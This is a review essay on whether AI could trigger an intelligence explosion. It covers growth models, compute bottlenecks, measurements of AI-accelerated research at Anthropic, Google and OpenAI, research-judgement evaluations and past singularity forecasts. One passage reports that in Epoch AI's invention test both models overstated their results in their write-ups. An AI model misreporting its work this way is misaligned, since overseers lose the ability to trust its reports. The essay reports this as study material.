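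### A weaker claim that is easier to defend

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reply to recent critics by distinguishing a strong and a weak version of the singularity hypothesis. The strong version makes the kind of growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks. The weak version claims little more than a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version is supported by better arguments and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate.

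Much of Thorstad's argument does little to undermine the weak version. Diminishing returns and physical limits are reasons to expect growth to end, but it could still reach a hundredfold gain first. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

The two sides still disagree about how much the weak version matters. Thorstad argues that slower progress gives rival projects time to catch up and gives people time to learn and react, so one AI system would be less likely to dominate the rest. Anyone who thinks less powerful machines could cause a catastrophe would also need to explain in more detail how, which is a fair demand. But a burst that squeezed several years of progress into a few months would leave people much less time to react, even if it then stopped, and Thorstad's five reasons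 don't make a burst of that size unlikely.

### Do copies of one researcher add up?

The forecasts also assume that running twice as many AI researchers is as useful as hiring twice as many people. Critics of *Rebooting the Singularity* object that each new human colleague brings different training and ideas, while copies of a model are identical and share the same blind spots. Doubling the number of copies may therefore help less than doubling the number of people.

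Kirk-Giannini has answered with an imaginary engineer called Ava. If a laboratory could duplicate her, every copy would be as talented as the original, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The copies would start with the same ideas, but like other engineers they could retrain and come up with new ones. This argument is persuasive for the first few copies but much less so for the millionth, and the models require millions.

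Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, similarly argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies of a current AI model would share the same mistakes, even if each were as clever as Einstein. A hundred Einsteins might therefore have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr. Trammell expects this to improve because developers can alter an artificial network much more easily than anyone can alter a brain, so AI teams might eventually think more diversely than human ones.

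A harder limit is how much work a team can do at the same time. In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell doubts this. According to the equation, enough engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, but they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually in several rounds. Many AI experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones.

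Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual forecast stands. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't keep accelerating it.

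Nobody has properly measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and recording the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. AI agents would probably start with an advantage over human researchers, since new copies can share code and records without years of training, but a large initial gain doesn't mean the limit will keep rising.

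### The computing-power objection

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If each idea needs a large experiment, a million new researchers with no extra computers would spend most of their time waiting to run their tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025) model this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, with labour and computing power combining to produce research effort.

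The effect of a shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily researchers and computers can replace each other. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computers by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, whichever is scarcer holds back the whole process.

Suppose that labour and computing power carry equal weight and start at equal levels, and that the number of researchers then rises a millionfold while computing power stays fixed. The table shows how much research effort results and what must be true for software progress to become explosive.

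| σ | Rise in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most 2-fold | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | half of λ exceeds β |
| 2 | about 250,000-fold | λ exceeds β, so r is above 1 |

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, growth accelerates in the last row but not in the middle one. In the first row, growth would not accelerate at any realistic value of r. Whitfill and Wu point out that if ideas got easier to find, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which they consider implausible.

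To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024, and a company that can easily replace staff with computing should respond by buying far more computing. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that when staff became twice as expensive relative to computing, companies used about six times as much computing per employee. On this evidence, a shortage of computing power would not stop a software explosion.

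Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. In this version, the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

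The two versions give opposite answers because they measure the price of computing differently. A unit of computation became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the relevant price is that of a unit of computation, they spent a larger share on something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if computing could replace staff. If it is the price of an experiment near the frontier, they spent a larger share on something that had become more expensive, as one would expect if they couldn't manage without it.

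Better algorithms don't remove this obstacle. They get more out of each experiment, but also out of the largest training run, so the experiment needed to test the next idea grows at the same rate. Learning to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones would help. If a test at a thousandth of full size were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many tests, but that would be a one-off gain. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models.

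The second estimate is shakier. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the data contain no real variation in the input whose effect they wanted to measure. Whitfill and Wu say the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate uses better data but leaves out the possibility that worries the sceptics. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Companies could improve it by publishing how they divide their computing power between experiments, training and running AI researchers.

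### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Language models learned largely from internet text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers can already partly make up for this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits AI research, where many improvements are quick to test, better than biology, where experiments are slower and more expensive. A shortage of data may therefore hold back AI in other fields more than in AI research.

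Tasks that AI can't do are a more general problem. If people always had to do a fixed share of the research, they would limit its speed no matter how many machines did the rest. In Tadepalli's model, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. An explosion is still possible, but only if the share shrinks quickly enough and machines also become more efficient at the tasks they already do. Without those efficiency gains, the same computers would have to cover more and more tasks.

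Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. Since 2023, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled about every 131 days, and each doubling would automate roughly 60 percent of the work that people still do. After crediting about half of that progress to bigger computers, Tadepalli finds that the human share is shrinking 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, with an uncertainty range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency, with an r of 1.07, is the more likely obstacle.

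In 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect how widely the published figures differ. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, far more than knowing any other input would.

The estimate for hard-to-automate tasks depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Some things a good researcher does, such as dropping an unpromising idea, take a minute but might be among the last that AI learns. If so, the share of research done by humans would shrink more slowly than the estimate based on time horizons.

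Finally, training runs can last three months or more, and a company can't learn everything about a new model until training ends. Developers could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. Ord showed that a minimum time for each round of improvement would turn an explosion into very fast exponential growth, so long training runs limit the speed of progress but don't stop it.

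### Several loops at once

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, look beyond software and model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for adding up such loops. The strength of a link is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, and progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose existing software contributes directly to further improvement with a strength of 0.5. Suppose also that a 1 percent improvement in software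 makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up software research by 0.5 percent. This second loop has a strength of 0.4, so the total is 0.9 and growth slows. Adding a chip loop with a strength of 0.2 would raise the total to 1.1, and growth would accelerate even though each loop is below 1.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other sectors led to a singularity within six years. In their model, tasks that resist automation don't change the outcome if the automation of other tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure depends on the assumption that software research is fully automated, and "singularity" here means only that the equations reach infinity. Still, the result shows why an obstacle to the software loop might not block the whole process.

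Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop could drive accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are the researchers' judgments, and the loops with the higher odds are also slower because they depend on building factories.

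Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that the loops would sustain acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the current increase is about 9 percent, though they think it has been rising.

### Is intelligence one scale?

Another objection is that "more intelligent" has no single meaning. Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay against the "myth" of superhuman AI that intelligence isn't one dimension along which machines surpass people. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at everything else. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised the problem of measurement in a 2016 paper that gave six reasons to think a singularity unlikely. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh also asked why the human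 level should be a special threshold after which machines suddenly start to improve themselves. Yampolskiy examined all six reasons in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

The usual reply, which Chalmers anticipated, is that the argument requires only the ability to do AI research. The economists' equations measure how much research a fixed set of computers can do, not how intelligent they are. The human level matters because people currently do the research, so a machine that can replace them adds to the workforce that improves machines.

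Thorstad finds a gap in Chalmers's version of this reply. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing machines, so Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is weak evidence about intelligence. If the argument is instead about design ability, the example works only if Turing's machines could themselves design machines to some degree, and it isn't obvious that they could. This second objection doesn't apply to current AI systems, which do write and test AI software.

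Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as improving scores on tests of AI research, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. A self-improvement loop might raise narrow capabilities very quickly while medicine, politics and most other work changed much more slowly. That would be an explosion in research ability, but it would fall short of superintelligence as Bostrom defined it.

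## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI now does much of the work of AI research, and it has probably sped up progress at one leading company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nobody has shown that the speed-up sustains itself, as an intelligence explosion would require. A company can hand most of its coding to AI and progress no faster if something other than coding limits its pace. It can also double its pace once, because of AI or some other change, and then stay at the new pace.

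### How much of the work AI does

In January 2025, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved for use. By May 2026 they wrote over 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Chan and colleagues. A newer and more demanding measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

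The share of the work that AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If the 26 percent once took up 26 percent of the researchers' time and now takes none, the researchers would finish only about 1.35 times as fast, because they would still have to do the other 74 percent. AI also helps with much of that remaining work, so the true gain could be larger, but it can't be calculated from the share alone.

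In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers each produced about eight times as much code as before the company had coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to the technology site The Decoder. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain, and the company thought even that was a little high.

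Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started an online discussion of what such figures imply for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that developers now write a lot of code that they would once have considered not worth writing. One participant in the discussion described testing more product ideas than before, more cheaply, and finding good ones about as often.

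### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest attempt to measure the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

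The public version of the report centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

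Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October and had not released them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In an earlier document that didn't include the newest models, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7.

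The index may also make the models look better than they are. METR warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Ramez Naam, a sceptical writer on technology, goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tests a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on messy everyday work.

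METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to Anthropic's use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

Faster AI progress could also come from a new training method, without AI doing any of the research. In 2024, developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, to train "reasoning models" that work through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, long before AI agents could do much research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous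 blogger on the forum LessWrong, points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, at a different time, so Anthropic may have adopted the same method later.

METR partly agrees, since it thought that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. They disagree about 2026, and readers can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but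 said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall effect could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

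METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on its observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of a measured speed-up than it might seem.

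### Google's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the technology news site Decrypt, the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

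About 12 percent of code changes at Google have no human steering, while 26 percent of research work at Anthropic has only high-level supervision. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different kinds of work and Google might count high-level direction as steering.

In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *The News International*. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is compatible with a steady trend. A rapidly growing field needs new sources of improvement as old ones run out, and AI assistance could be replacing gains that Google previously got elsewhere. But his statement was an opinion about causes, unlike the measurements in the October report.

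### A sharp turn in OpenAI's training curve

OpenAI has published a different kind of record, of how well its models predict text. In pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast quantity of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics for the company. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next fragment rose from 37 to 47 percent.

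*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line was nearly flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's gains came mostly from reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments, which can change the score of an otherwise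 identical model.

Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, a point Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made in reply to OpenAI. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives some of the comparisons in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1.

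Even if the turn in 2026 is real, AI may not have caused most of it. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a sudden run of AI discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### Can AI decide what to try?

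Writing code faster helps less if people still have to come up with every idea, so several groups have tested research judgement separately. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did all the programming, so differences in coding skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have gone from matching the best experts to being 2.3 times as efficient in less than four months.

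Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

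In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle whole projects. The agents did all the engineering on two research questions that human researchers had already answered but not yet published. Those researchers judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two projects are a small sample, but the judges knew the questions unusually well.

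METR has also compared the cost of AI and human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the method. METR estimated that a further speed-up of 1 percent costs about $2,500 of human labour, though it considered this figure very uncertain. At that rate, $10,000 would buy roughly 4 percent. METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000, starting from an already highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best AI systems were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. Stronger models have come out since.

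### Why these results are compatible

Most of these findings are what we would expect if AI models were excellent at engineering but poor at invention. Staff told METR that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, who still choose the direction. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues had AI work without human help, and the results were much worse. The results in *TasteVal* fall between these, because choosing informative experiments for a set task is easier than inventing a method.

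Companies may also differ. Anthropic's index starts from a period when its models were improving more slowly than they later did, and it may include a late gain from reinforcement learning. Google's index shows no comparable break. AI could have sped up progress by the same amount at both companies, with the effect visible in one index and hidden in the other by a slowdown in other sources of progress.

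Large productivity gains for individual employees can coexist with a modest gain for the company. In October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, as The Indian Express reported. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered informal polls with little thought, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the estimate were right, a twelvefold gain in labour would raise research effort only about 3.5-fold, assuming that labour and computing power matter equally to research and that computing power stays the same. If researchers also duplicate one another's work, with the λ of 0.6 used earlier as an illustration, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. This result is close to METR's estimate, but that is a coincidence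 of the chosen values.

### What would show a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion and think AI has not yet achieved it.

No company has held its staff and computing power constant, so a researcher would have to subtract the effect of their growth and then track the pace of progress over several generations of models. Suppose that AI has doubled the pace, and that staff and computing power then stop growing. If the pace stays at double the old rate, AI is a very useful tool, and growth is still exponential but faster. If the next generation of models raises the pace to 2.5 times the old rate and the one after that to 3.2 times, AI is speeding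 up its own development in a self-sustaining loop.

Companies could produce some of this evidence without freezing their budgets. They could give the newest model to one group of researchers and the previous model to a similar group with equal computing power, then compare how much each group reduced the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. This would measure how much one generation of model improvement raises research output, a part of the feedback loop that current estimates base on engineers' impressions. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report the fraction of research contributions that come from AI.

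The public evidence so far fits a one-time increase in the pace of progress better than a self-reinforcing acceleration. nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's scores as roughly a straight line before late 2025 and a steeper straight line afterwards, though the data are sparse and noisy, and a year is a short time for a curve to show. METR, which had access to much more information, found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it said it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks.

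## How well have forecasts of the singularity held up?

No forecast of the singularity has come true yet, and the oldest ones have failed. Forecasters who extended long historical trends have mostly predicted dates that were too early. In the past two years, however, experts forecasting AI's next advances have mostly expected them later than they arrived, and some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

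Forecasters date the singularity in two ways. Some fit a curve to past values of something measurable, such as the price of computing, and extend it to the level that would matter. Others survey experts and combine their answers.

### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known user of the first method. His law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation is used to build the next. The main evidence is the growth in calculations per second that a dollar buys. Kurzweil traces it from about 1900 through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When one kind reached its limits, another replaced it.

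Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, bases its forecasts on this curve. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020. He allowed most of another decade for scientists to work out the brain's software, and so predicted human-level AI in 2029. He then extended the curve to 2045 and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

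Even if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than estimated, the hardware date would slip by only ten years, assuming computing per dollar doubled every year. The software step is much weaker, because no trend shows when researchers will find the right algorithms. The 2045 date also refers to a different event from the one Good described. According to Marcus in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Kurzweil told *TIME* that the singularity is the moment when people merge with AI through brain–computer interfaces and become much smarter. Machines could overtake unaided people long before such a merger.

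Kurzweil has also made many smaller predictions that people can already check. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 86 percent as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for that year, and they gave a lower score. Part of the gap comes from how people count. According to a discussion in *Assessing Kurzweil*, the two sides split the same passages into different numbers of predictions, and the word "is" in a prediction about a technology could mean always, usually or at least once.

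Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 of them, rating 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide on the rest, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Many of the failures involved virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that make the caller seem present. Cheaper computing made such products possible but did not create demand for them. Other futurists have done no better. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3 percent, though probably by a different standard.

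### Dates that have come due

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that engineers would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. They did not, although he was right that large artificial neural networks would be the way forward.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge forecast that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recalls. That deadline passed in 2023, so the forecast failed unless the methods that developers are still improving count as the "means." Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast has four years left, but because its window spans 25 years, an arrival near the end would be only modest evidence of forecasting skill.

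The most precise date came from outside AI. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them with the formula

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where N is the population, t is the date, K is about 179 billion and k is 0.99. Because k is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before t₀. It doubles each time the remaining time halves, and at t₀ it becomes infinite. The best value for t₀ was 2026.87, which is Friday, November 13, 2026.

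The reasoning resembles the argument for an intelligence explosion. In most species, crowding increases competition and slows population growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and colleagues supposed that a larger population would become better at keeping itself alive. Their formula corresponds to an exponent p of about 2 in the growth equation used earlier for AI, which means strongly hyperbolic growth.

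The formula matched the old estimates to within about 7 percent. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have found the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the forecast seemed to be getting more accurate. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that even in 1994, population was slightly ahead of the curve.

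The formula gives a population of 6.9 billion for 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and nearly 27 billion for 2020, when it was less than 8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that on the predicted day, researchers held a conference in Vienna on the end of the world.

A warning sign was visible in the growth rate decades earlier. In 1994, population had to be growing by about 3 percent a year to stay on the curve. Actual growth had peaked at just over 2 percent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5 percent, half the required rate. The total was still on schedule because it responds slowly to changes in growth.

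Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way, but that margin reflects only how far past population estimates fell from their curve. It doesn't account for the chance that the formula would stop applying, as it did when richer and better-educated families began to have fewer children. Beneath the paper's title, they made the date conditional on population growing as it had for the past two thousand years, and on the last page they argued that holding population steady would require smaller families.

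This failure doesn't show that a loop of self-improving AI would break in the same way. Population growth stopped accelerating because greater wealth no longer led to more people, whereas a company can spend its income directly on more computers. But the failure does show that someone who watches only the level of a curve may learn very late that the process behind it has changed.

### S-curves

The usual alternative to endless growth is the S-curve, or logistic curve, in which growth is nearly exponential at first, slows as space or resources run out, and stops at a ceiling. The population of fruit flies in a milk bottle follows this curve closely. The physicist Theodore Modis has long criticised Kurzweil, arguing that apparently exponential trends are usually the early part of an S-curve.

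The early part of a growth curve is a poor guide to its ceiling. For example, three quantities could all start at 1 and initially grow by about 65 percent a year, even though one has a ceiling of 100, another has a ceiling of 10,000 and the last has none.

| | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 years | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| After 20 years | 100 | 6,900 | 22,000 |

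After four years, the lowest and highest figures are only about 6 percent apart, less than the scatter in the population data, so any of the three curves could fit the data well.

Kurzweil answers that a new technology starts its own S-curve as the old one levels off, so the combined trend keeps rising. This pattern has held in computing for more than a century, but that doesn't guarantee that the next replacement will arrive on time.

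S-curves are a problem for sceptics too, because nobody knows in advance where the bend will be. AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters then had to decide whether the faster trend would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to having often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

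### What researchers say when asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series of expert surveys. It conducted the latest one in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, describes the method. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 replies remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

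The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year by which this had a 50 percent chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

| Survey | 50 percent date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast date moved 17 years closer. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes a "moving horizon" in older predictions, which tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were made. The last two surveys fall within that range, but the first two don't, and the forecast date has moved earlier instead of receding as time passes.

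The wording of the question affects the forecast more than the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date given a 50 percent chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, and the survey's researchers could not fully explain the gap. In the 2023 survey, the date for occupations was 2116, according to ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*.

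The same survey contains a worse inconsistency. Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, twelve years after machines were supposed to be better than people at everything. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and 28 years earlier than forecast. The survey probably also underrepresented the researchers who should know most about progress at the leading companies, because those companies now publish little at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

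A smaller, more recent survey comes closer to the question of an intelligence explosion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results of an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. About 26 percent thought that AI could already help build better versions of itself with little human involvement, another 21 percent expected this within two years, and 3 percent thought it would never happen. Someone who thinks AI can improve itself this way could still expect diminishing returns to keep the process from accelerating.

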